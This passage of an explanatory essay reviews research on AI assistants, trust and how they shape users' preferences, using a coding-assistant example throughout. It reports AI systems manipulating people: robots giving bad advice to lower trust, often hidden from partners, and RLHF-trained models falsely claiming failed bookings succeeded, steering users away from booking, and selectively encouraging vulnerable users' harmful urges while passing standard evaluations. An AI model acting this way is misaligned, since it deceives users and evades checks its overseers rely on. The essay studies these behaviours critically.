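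Suppose there is a threat and trust is 0.3. Under the reverse-psychology model, the person wears the gear 30% of the time if the robot honestly advises it, and 70% of the time if the robot advises against it. The bad advice then proves wrong, which lowers trust and makes the trick more likely to work at the next site. Trust of 0.2 is as useful to this robot as trust of 0.8, so when trust is near the middle, the planner sometimes lowers it on purpose.

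The disuse model removes this incentive. A distrustful person relies on their own judgement, so bad advice never makes the right choice more likely, and the robot gains from being trusted because it detects threats more accurately than the person does. Whether the planner manipulates the person therefore depends on how a distrustful person is assumed to behave. A coding assistant that assumed reverse psychology would recommend the rewrite to a suspicious user to get them to choose the repair.

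Guo and colleagues tried to correct this by giving the robot a bonus whenever its advice proved right. The bonus shrank from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last. It stopped most of the manipulation at early sites, but the robot still manipulated a distrustful person at the last site, where it had no further use for their trust.

The bonus reduced performance only slightly when trust started high. When trust started at 0.33 and people did the opposite, as the robot expected, the bonus lowered average performance from −768 to −833. But if the robot expected people to do the opposite and they ignored it instead, the bonus raised performance from −809 to −763. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a later method that also encourages the robot to gain trust but keeps the loss in task reward below a chosen limit.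 The designer still has to decide how much performance to give up for honesty.

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, tried to discourage the same trick in a simulated card game. An opponent lays cards face down and says what they are, and the robot's partner decides whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. The robot secretly knows whether the opponent is cheating and advises the partner. The partner can see the cards and check the advice only after making an accusation.

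ToP-ToM adds a reward for trust when trust is low. Yu and colleagues compared it with a robot that considered only the team's results and one that received a reward for trust at all times:

| Robot's reward | Reverse psychology the partner could discover | Reverse psychology that stayed hidden | Correct decisions by a distrustful partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team results only | 3,484 times | 454 times | 73% |
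| Team results and trust | 1,338 times | 1,547 times | 54% |
| ToP-ToM | 192 times | 1,468 times | 42% |

ToP-ToM used the trick less than half as often as the robot that considered only results, but the partner couldn't discover 88% of its uses, compared with 12% of the other robot's. The reward penalized the loss of trust, which an undiscovered trick doesn't cause. Yu and colleagues describe the hidden uses as the best policy because they help the team without harming trust. However, the method largely failed to make the robot honest. Distrustful partners also did worse with it than with random advice, with which they decided correctly 53% of the time.

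### What one argument does to the next

Trust also affects when to argue for a repair. Suppose a user agrees with probability equal to their trust, which starts at 50/100, or 0.5, and follows Guo and colleagues' rule. If the user accepts a repair and it turns out well, trust rises to 60/110, about 0.55. If it turns out badly, trust falls to 50/120, about 0.42. A refusal leaves trust unchanged.

Now suppose that ten similar choices will follow, that repair really is better by 1 in each, and that the assistant argues once each time at a cost of 0.32. Ignoring further changes in trust, those ten arguments are worth 1.80 at the starting level, 2.25 after a success and 0.97 after a failure. An assistant that is 80% sure about today's repair loses 0.02 by arguing for it if only today counts. But the argument also changes the value of the later ones by

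$$0.5 \times (0.8 \times 0.45 - 0.2 \times 0.83) \approx 0.10,$$

so it becomes worthwhile. For an assistant that is only 60% sure, the effect on later arguments is about −0.03, which is a further reason to stay quiet.

All of this requires the user to find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. People answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers gave the adviser an answer to defend in each conversation. In the first four, that answer was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant's answer.

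In the third experiment, 420 people took part, and the last question was one that they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The researchers randomly decided who learned the correct answer after each question. Among those who talked with the model, the share it persuaded to adopt the wrong answer was:

| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
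| People did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant. People adjusted to the model's record only when they could see it. The 67% also shows that even deserved trust can be risky, because a perfect record helped the model talk people out of something they knew.

People's trust in the model also started high. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and told everyone the correct answers, people accepted the model's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them. By the last conversation, they accepted it 90% of the time if the model had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The rise from 83% to 90% was not significant, but acceptance rose from 74% to 90% in a fairer comparison, where the model was equally likely to be right at the start and the end. How often human advisers had been right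 made little difference to whether people accepted their answers (51% and 45%).

A new user of a language-model assistant may accept its first arguments before it has earned any trust, so early, honest warnings may be more useful than easy tasks that build confidence. This is almost the reverse of the glass problem, where people were too wary of a robot that never failed.

Advice about plans rarely gets feedback as clear as Jones and colleagues gave. A test can show within seconds whether a repaired module works, but a user who chose the repair never sees how a rewrite would have gone. If the user insists on the rewrite instead and it takes three weeks longer than planned, the assistant may have been right to recommend the repair, or the repair might have taken even longer. The assistant can make later comparison easier by writing down a checkable prediction, such as how many files each plan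 will change, and reporting its misses as readily as its successes.

### Competence and motives

After the assistant broke her build, Ana doubted its *competence* and refused the repair. If she learned that it had broken the build on purpose to make her check its work more carefully, she would have reason to doubt its *motives*. A repaired module that passed her tests wouldn't reassure her much then, because she would wonder why the assistant had chosen to do well this time.

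The formal models leave out this second kind of trust. Chen and colleagues assume that people judge the robot mainly by its ability and don't expect it to deceive them. Deliberate failure works under that assumption, but someone who discovered the trick would have good reason to start expecting deception. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their model also focuses on ability and suggest adding benevolence and integrity. In the card game, discovering the robot's trick affects trust in the same way as receiving wrong advice.

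People also find it hard to tell a mistaken adviser from a deceptive one. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the consistently wrong model had been instructed to mislead. Participants noticed that it was often wrong, but on a seven-point scale they rated honest error (5.7) and an instruction to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely explanations. To judge an assistant's motives, users may therefore need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a record of its instructions or a test by someone else.

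Agreeing with users can make them trust an assistant's competence and motives more, even if neither has improved. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked with a sycophantic model rated it higher on capability and integrity. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective assistant lower on respect than an ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones. Rewarding an assistant for gaining users' trust would therefore give it an incentive to stop contradicting them, even when their plans are about to fail.

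Some designers set requirements for trust directly. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that must finish its route with at least a 50% chance that the driver's trust is 6 or more out of 7. This requirement is reasonable if the car deserves that much trust, but it doesn't depend on whether the car does.

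More trust isn't always better. If the robot succeeds with the wine glass 70% of the time, a person who is 80% confident in it lets it try and loses 0.6 on average. If it succeeds 90% of the time, a person who is only 70% confident takes over and gives up 1.8. Trust is most useful when it matches the robot's reliability with the particular object. Similarly, if a coding assistant is good at small repairs but often breaks database migrations, the user should accept the repairs readily and check every migration, which requires a different level of trust for each task.

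## When preferences and openness change

A user's trust can change, and so can their preferences and openness. Suppose a user refuses a repair on Monday and asks for one on Thursday, although the assistant hasn't argued for it in between. This change has at least four possible explanations.

The user may have *new information*. Suppose they learned on Tuesday that their old database would stay in service for another five years, which removed their reason for a rewrite. They still want the same things but have changed their mind about how to get them. The assistant can check that the database is staying and then start the repair.

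Monday's refusal may have come from a passing mood, since the user had been up all night with a bug and wanted the old code gone. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that states such as hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. If a mood explains the refusal, the user's position on Thursday could equally be the result of a different mood.

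The user may form a preference only when the assistant asks for one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave the classic demonstration of such *constructed preferences*. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been using a stored ranking, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times. Similarly, a user might choose a rewrite over a repair when the assistant asks which plan they want, but value the repair at more days when it asks how many days each plan is worth.

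Finally, *the assistant may have produced the preference*. Since Monday it has praised every small fix and said little about the user's new code, and the user has come to enjoy making small fixes. No one lied or argued, and the user may not have noticed.

The last two explanations overlap, because a question can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran describe asking people for their preferences as itself an intervention. They also cite research showing that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Dmitri asked for a rewrite without much thought, so he might become attached to it just by confirming it when the assistant asks. It would be safer to ask what he needs from the program before asking which plan he prefers. If he gives opposite answers when asked in two different ways, the assistant should conclude he hasn't settled on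 a plan.

Some apparent changes of mind are only noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others varied with no clear pattern. Models trained on people's choices were less accurate for participants whose answers were unstable.

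Noise at that level makes a single reversal weak evidence of a real change in preference. Suppose one user in ten has come to prefer a repair since Monday, and that all users state the opposite of their preference 10% of the time. Of 100 users, nine of the ten who changed their minds ask for a repair, and so do nine of the 90 who still prefer a rewrite. A request for a repair is therefore as likely to be noise as a real change, and the assistant should confirm it before deleting new code.

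### How a belief about openness should age

The assistant's estimate of the user's openness should also change with time. After one refusal, its mean estimate is 0.25. If openness never changes, the estimate should stay there until the user does something informative. Now suppose that each day brings a 10% chance that the user's openness is drawn afresh from the starting distribution, which has a mean of 0.5. After *n* days without further evidence, the mean is

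$$0.9^n \times 0.25 + (1-0.9^n) \times 0.5.$$

| Days since the refusal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean openness | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.318 | 0.336 |

Another argument is worthwhile when the mean is above 0.32, so the assistant should raise the repair again on the fourth day. If the user refuses then, the mean falls to 0.19 and takes six more days to pass 0.32 again. After that, the assistant would bring up the repair about once a week for as long as the user refused.

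The result depends heavily on the drift rate. An assistant that assumes a daily rate of 50% would estimate the user's mean openness at 0.375 the next morning and would argue every day. If the user's openness is fixed, the second argument loses 0.07 on average, the third 0.15 and the fourth 0.20. The user would experience this as nagging. An assistant that assumes a rate of 1% would wait until the 33rd day. If the true rate is 10%, the user's mean openness is about 0.49 by then, and the assistant has missed four weeks in which raising the subject was worthwhile.

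This example assumes that the rewrite hasn't started. Once the user has half of a new program, the threshold is 0.53. Waiting can only bring the mean back towards 0.5, so the assistant should not raise the repair again unless something else changes.

A single drift rate also can't suit every refusal. A refusal from exhaustion may no longer hold the next morning, while Carla, who hates the old code, may give the same answer all year. If a user refuses because their manager has ruled out repairs, the refusal will stand until the manager changes that decision. The assistant could ask, "Is that a no for today or for this project?" It could also estimate drift without pressing anyone, by recording how often users who refused a plan later ask for it unprompted. That would miss users who would agree if the assistant raised the subject again, so it would probably underestimate the rate.

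### Whose preferences count

Estimating how a user's preferences change doesn't settle which of them the assistant should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), gives this problem a formal model, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). An ordinary decision process has one reward function. In a DR-MDP, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action *a* can change both the outside situation *s* and the person:

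$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward} = R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The θ in the reward has no time index because the model doesn't specify which version of the person should evaluate each step. The designer has to make that choice unless the same policy is best according to every version the person could become.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently values this at −100, but if he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values seeing more at +100. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. In a third, clickbait briefly pleases a user but makes them think less of all later recommendations.

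Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the system should maximise:

| Standard | Preferences that score each step | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Derek becomes a poet and stays one, though he hates it |
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, even if there is only one step |
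| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Derek again, because his ambition was his own |
| Constrained real-time | Those at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | A therapy chatbot may not help anyone change |
| Myopic | Those at that step, ignoring all later ones | The system shows clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Derek again, if the designer picks his ambition |
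| ParetoUD | Every set, each of which must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | With Bob, only doing nothing qualifies |

The initial standard protects whatever preferences the person has at the start, so it may be less safe than it looks. Under this standard, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system should show him conspiracies indefinitely, and if he loses interest, it should draw him back in. In a DR-MDP, retraining the system later wouldn't necessarily help, because by then Bob would ask for more of them.

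The researchers propose ParetoUD ("UD" stands for *unambiguously desirable*), which allows influence that every version of the person would accept. They acknowledge that in many settings this leaves only inaction, and conclude that designers must either be cautious and give up much of a system's usefulness or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles this.

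We can't make those judgements from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe good and bad influence. Suppose Bob dislikes piano practice but comes to love it after the system persuades him to try it. His values could be the same −100 and +100, but many people would approve of the persuasion. The difference is in how he changed and what he changed into, which the reward functions don't represent.

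### Carla under three standards

The standards also give different answers in the program example. Carla prefers a rewrite even after accounting for its extra cost, so suppose a rewrite is now worth 11 to her and a repair 10, the reverse of the usual figures. If the assistant talks her into one repair, she will come to enjoy making old code work. From then on, a repair will be worth 12 to her and a rewrite 9. Suppose also that persuasion always succeeds and opposing her carries no penalty.

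| Preferences used | One program: rewrite | One program: repair | Four programs: all rewrites | Four programs: all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 11 | 10 | 44 | 40 |
| Real-time | 11 | 10 | 44 | 46 |
| Final | 11 | 12 | 44 | 48 |

The initial standard always favours the rewrites that Carla asks for, and the final standard always favours persuading her. The real-time standard favours a rewrite if she has one program and persuasion if she has four, because with four her new enthusiasm has time to make up for the first repair. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this real-time result for preferences that can change only once. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward than the person could get without changing, the real-time standard favours changing them when the system plans far enough ahead.

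Planning only one job at a time would remove this incentive here, but it also prevents a system from accounting for later harm, as with clickbait.

The result under ParetoUD depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means helping with the rewrites Carla asked for, persuasion fails the test, because on her present preferences four repairs are worth 40 and four rewrites are worth 44. If it means leaving her to work alone, and that is worth only 8 per program on either set of preferences, both plans pass. Neither plan is better on both sets, so ParetoUD doesn't rank one above the other. The designer of a coding assistant would have to decide which comparison is right, and Carroll and colleagues recognise that a do-nothing action can be hard to define in practice.

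### Replies and later proposals

Kanwal and Tran accept the dynamic-reward model but find ParetoUD too conservative, since influence on preferences is natural. They also think the model oversimplifies preferences. In their account, people have short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to their identity, and values, and these can conflict. Carla might want the old code gone today, need a working program by Friday, and think of herself as someone who finishes what she starts.

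They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it changes the person. One limit restricts how much conflict it may create between the layers of preference. Another restricts how strongly the person may reject the result when looking back from their final preferences. They also want the system to avoid manipulating people, keep their beliefs accurate and leave them more capable.

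These limits would rule out some bad policies that a single reward score would allow. A persuader that helped Carla repair her code but left her ashamed of her work could break the limit on inner conflict, even if it scored well overall. But someone still has to decide how much conflict or regret is too much, and the limit on regret uses preferences that the system may have shaped. Kanwal and Tran present the mathematics as a sketch to build on.

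Personalisation raises a related difficulty. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) concerns where a model's habit of agreeing comes from, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) concerns what happens when its picture of the user goes out of date. An assistant that aims at the preferences it has inferred so far doesn't allow for later changes in the user or in society. If it also learns from choices it has influenced, it can mistake its own effect for the user's taste. For example, after recommending a dozen repairs, a coding assistant might record that the user "prefers repairs" and recommend another for that reason. It could reduce this error by recording which choices followed its own recommendations and giving them less weight.

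### What training on approval teaches

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final standard, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. If so, a model could learn to change people in ways that improve its ratings.

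Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

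The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead. A coding assistant could learn the same habit if its rewrites often failed and users blamed it. It would recommend repairs because they protected its ratings, and its arguments might sound like sincere concern for the user.

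In another setting, simulated users talked to a therapy chatbot about harmful urges such as drug use. Only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges. It learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An assistant's claim to be steering someone for their own good is therefore poor evidence that it is doing so.

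These results show what such training can produce, but not how often it does. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and the largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. They also trained over conversations of up to ten steps, which might be expected to produce more elaborate manipulation. They found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

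*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a more recent paper on chat models in public use, found that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. When the model asked a clarifying question, users often left it unrated and rated the final answer instead, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. A coding assistant trained directly on that predictor could learn to stop asking what Dmitri needs. The developers still used the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

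Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a mathematical condition for this kind of drift. To a first approximation, training makes a model endorse the user's stated belief more often if answers that endorse it earn a higher average reward than answers that don't. They also derive a penalty for agreement that prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. Training on human preferences may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that one earlier study found it in models before any such training, but that a check on OpenAI's untuned models did not reproduce the result.

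### How much of the plan came from the assistant

An assistant can shape what a user wants without disagreeing with them, by filling in details they left open. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for measuring this. It breaks each goal into requirements that someone could check separately, then traces who introduced each one and what prompted it. If the assistant's draft leads the user to ask for something new, CoTrace counts this as indirect influence by the assistant.

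Across 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI did 11–26% of the work of shaping goals. It rarely set the overall objective but contributed more to specific requirements. In a comparison on data analysis, chat assistants introduced 47% of the requirements, while more autonomous agents introduced only 6%. The agents mostly acted first and reported afterwards, so they had fewer occasions to propose anything.

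In simulations, the assistant's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave only loose directions. This didn't improve the final result, since the number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with quality. A user who says only "rewrite this" may therefore choose the plan while the assistant chooses the language, the database and the structure of the code. A month later, the user may defend those decisions as their own.

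People may not notice this while it is happening. Ten participants planned trips with a language model and then reviewed their conversations with CoTrace. Nine said CoTrace showed them something they had missed. One said, "although I agree with the final outputs, I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On a five-point scale, their ratings of how much they had contributed to carrying out the work fell by 1.8 points. Some ratings of how much they had shaped the goals rose and others fell, with an average increase of only 0.2, so the study doesn't show that people generally take too much credit for their goals.

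CoTrace relies on language models to judge influence, though manual checks found these judgements over 90% accurate. It also measures who introduced a requirement, not whether the user's preferences changed. An assistant that suggests tests to a user who has always wanted them has added a requirement without changing what the user values. But the same record could help an assistant avoid mistaking choices it prompted for the user's own tastes. Before citing a user's preference for a database, the assistant could check whether it had originally suggested that database itself.

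### Choosing for a changed self

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem without an assistant. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, argued that ordinary decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions. She used *opting* for choices so large that they transform the person making them, and contrasted it with *converting* and with *drifting*, where a person is carried along. A choice between a repair and a rewrite is ordinary by this measure. But a year of small recommendations from an assistant could lead someone into a different career or way of working without their ever deciding to change, which looks more like drifting.

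The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these *transformative* choices and uses the example of becoming a parent. As Oxford University Press (2021) summarises her argument, certain common assumptions about rational decisions may leave people with no satisfactory reasons for making such a choice. This is partly because people may not know how they will value an experience unlike any they have had. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, question whether people have any preferences to base such a decision on. If they don't, constructed preferences would be a problem for major life choices as well as for bets.

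Pettigrew spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change how much he valued time with friends. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he proposes that a person should combine the values of their past, present and future selves in a weighted average. He suggests that, as a decision-maker, he is more like a group whose members disagree than like a single person.

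In the example of Carla's four programs, let *w* be the weight on the preferences she would have at the end, and 1 − *w* the weight on her present ones. Persuading her is worth 48*w* + 40(1 − *w*), or 40 + 8*w*. Helping with the rewrites is worth 44 whatever *w* is, because her preferences then stay the same. Persuasion is therefore better if *w* is above 0.5. The calculation is easy, but the whole disagreement is now about what *w* should be.

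Pettigrew's question is also about how people should choose for themselves. Carla has an authority to decide how much her future self should count that the assistant lacks. If the assistant makes that decision for her by setting *w* at 0.6, it gives itself permission to change her based on the approval of a future self who will exist only if it succeeds.

### Endorsement, consent to change and reversibility

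One proposed remedy is to ask whether the user endorses the change afterwards. Pettigrew describes a woman, Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months to conceive, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and prefer that child to any other, so she would probably endorse her decision later. But that seems a poor reason not to wait.

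Requiring that people later endorse their choices can also rule out every option. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, and she will regret having written something that falls short of them. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not having written a book that would have met them.

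If Carla says she is glad the assistant talked her into repairs, the assistant shouldn't treat that as much evidence that its advice was good, because she might have been just as content with four rewrites. Regret is more informative, particularly when the assistant's influence would have made her more likely to approve. If a user has heard only praise for repairs and still wishes they had rewritten the program, that is strong evidence against the assistant's advice.

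Another remedy is to consult *the user's preferences about how they change*. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. Spending time with her would change him in a way he already wants. A coding assistant has similar permission to encourage patience if a user says, "I give up on old code too quickly. Help me get more patient with it." That permission is limited, because the user hasn't asked to dislike new code, just as Giang wants only a little more frivolity.

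Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score actions, not changes from one reward function to another. Adding scores for such changes would help with Bob, who could say in advance that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. But after the change, he might say equally firmly that he wants to remain one. If the assistant always followed his latest wish about changing, it would preserve the effects of its own influence, but always following his earliest wish would stop him from growing. Many users also have no view about changing until someone asks, so asking may construct this preference too.

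*Reversibility* has the advantage that no one has to choose the right preferences in advance. If the assistant repairs a separate copy of the program, Carla can still go back to a rewrite. But this doesn't reverse the change in Carla, who may never want to use the unrepaired copy once she enjoys repairs. Bob could stop reading about conspiracies at any time, but the influence has removed his wish to stop. The assistant could stop recommending repairs and see what Carla asks for, but if she still prefers repairs, that might only show that the influence worked.

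Keeping every choice reversible can also defeat the user's purpose. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If he could cancel the agreement, he probably would once he retired. In a similar example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

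Suppose a user tells the coding assistant, "Don't let me start another rewrite," and later asks for one at 1 a.m. Refusing permanently would give their earlier self complete control, and starting at once would make the instruction pointless. The assistant could remind them of what they said, write down their reasons for the rewrite, and offer to begin in the morning if they still want it. By then a passing mood should have faded, but new information would still be a good reason to change the plan.

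## How language-model assistants respond to disagreement

Most language-model assistants respond to disagreement based on their training and guidance their developers have written, not by running planners like those in the table and bottle experiments. When a user asks for another rewrite at 1 a.m., such an assistant doesn't calculate the user's openness to changing course or subtract 0.32 for objecting.

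### Four replies to an objection

Suppose the assistant has recommended a repair, and the user answers, "No, rewrite it."

The assistant could *hold its judgement and refuse*, saying "A rewrite would be a mistake, so I won't write one." But the program belongs to the user, so the assistant would be taking over the user's decision. Refusing would be right in the case of the engineer who wants the dose check removed from an insulin pump.

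The assistant could defer to the user and help, while still giving its honest opinion: "I'd still repair it, because most of the faults are in one module. Here's the first file of the new version."

It could *capitulate*: "You're right, a rewrite is the better choice," although the user has given no reason.

Suppose the user instead says, "The library it depends on loses support next month." The assistant has *reconsidered for a reason* if it checks, finds that this is true, and replies, "Then I agree. You'd have to replace the repaired version almost immediately."

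In three of these cases the assistant writes the new program, so testers have to look at what it says. Most tests measure a *flip rate*, how often a model changes its stated answer after an objection. The flip rate doesn't distinguish capitulation from reconsideration, and it gives little information about whether an assistant that holds its judgement goes on to help.

### How training can reward agreement

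In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. The usual assumption is that

$$P(\text{raters prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that praises the user's plan to one that questions it. The reward model then scores the praise about 0.41 higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Raters may find the praise more pleasant to read, or lack the time to check whether the criticism is correct, even if they don't want flattery.

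Developers next train the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, training that fully optimises this objective multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5 to the power 1/β. An assistant that originally praised half of all plans would then praise 69% of them with β at 0.5, 88% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.1. A mild preference among raters can lead the assistant to praise nearly every plan because the training maximises the score rather than matching the raters' 60%.

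This explains how approval could produce sycophancy, but models may acquire much of it earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The models first learn to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example conversations, and finally to produce answers people prefer. The researchers measured how often each version abandoned a correct answer, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or validated the user too readily when giving personal advice.

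After training on example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Training on example conversations raised the personal-advice scores from 41–53% to about 75–84%, but the models abandoned correct answers most often before this training.

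These models have at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. The example conversations could also include replies from older assistants that had gone through preference training. If so, human approval would still be part of the cause.

### From early tests to the GPT-4o rollback

According to Yang and colleagues, Perez and colleagues showed that dialogue models echo their users' views, and Sharma and colleagues found the same tendency across commercial assistants. Sharma's group also found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an early experiment with ten models and seven tasks in which simply asking "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers.

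In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) cites this as a reason to test longer, free-form conversations, since earlier tests had focused on single replies to factual questions. Within a model family, larger models were up to 81% less sycophantic on its test, and models trained for reasoning were up to 22% less sycophantic.

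### Stating an opinion and expressing doubt

Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that "I think a rewrite is better" and "Are you sure about the repair?" affect different models, though the two objections may seem equally weak. They gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google short moral stories and asked whether the narrator had done wrong. They then repeated each exchange with and without a line of pushback, and counted only the extra verdict changes that the pushback produced.

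| Model | Extra changes after the user stated the opposite opinion | Extra changes after the user expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

For ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A developer who tested only one kind could choose a model that did badly on the other. Claude Opus 5 changed very little under either kind.

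Opposing opinions also swayed the models much more when they were unsure. The effect was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's answers varied from one attempt to the next. An assistant that only slightly favours a repair is therefore more likely to give in than one that sees an obvious reason for it. This does little harm if the plans are about equally good, but an assistant can also be unsure about a choice with serious consequences.

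Huang and Zhang then used arithmetic problems, where it is clear whether a changed answer is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation after an objection. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback, but in 70–91% of replies to four of the six civil objections. Of those replies, 85–94% reached the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing new working, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion.

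Whether such changes help depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it starts out right with probability *p*, abandons right answers at rate *a* and corrects wrong ones at rate *b*, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,a.$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, objections will make it more accurate only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones. Objections would make Haiku 4.5 less accurate even if it started out right only half the time.

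Redoing the work helps with a sum, but not with a fact the model doesn't know. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, challenges that add no information turn correct answers into wrong ones but don't fix wrong ones. A coding assistant is often closer to the arithmetic case because it can rerun the tests. Nine of the eleven models behind Huang and Zhang's figures ran with little or no reasoning before they answered, so users may get different behaviour when reasoning is on.

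### Arguments that go on

A user who keeps arguing is a harder test than one who objects once. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is wrong and never gives in. This user raised a new argument in every message, in conversations of up to 25 turns, choosing from 24 tactics, 23 of them fallacies. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, and the other half asked for advice that rested on a stereotype. The researchers counted a *collapse* when the assistant stated the false idea or stereotype as true in its own voice.

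| Model | False assumption, 5 turns | False assumption, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

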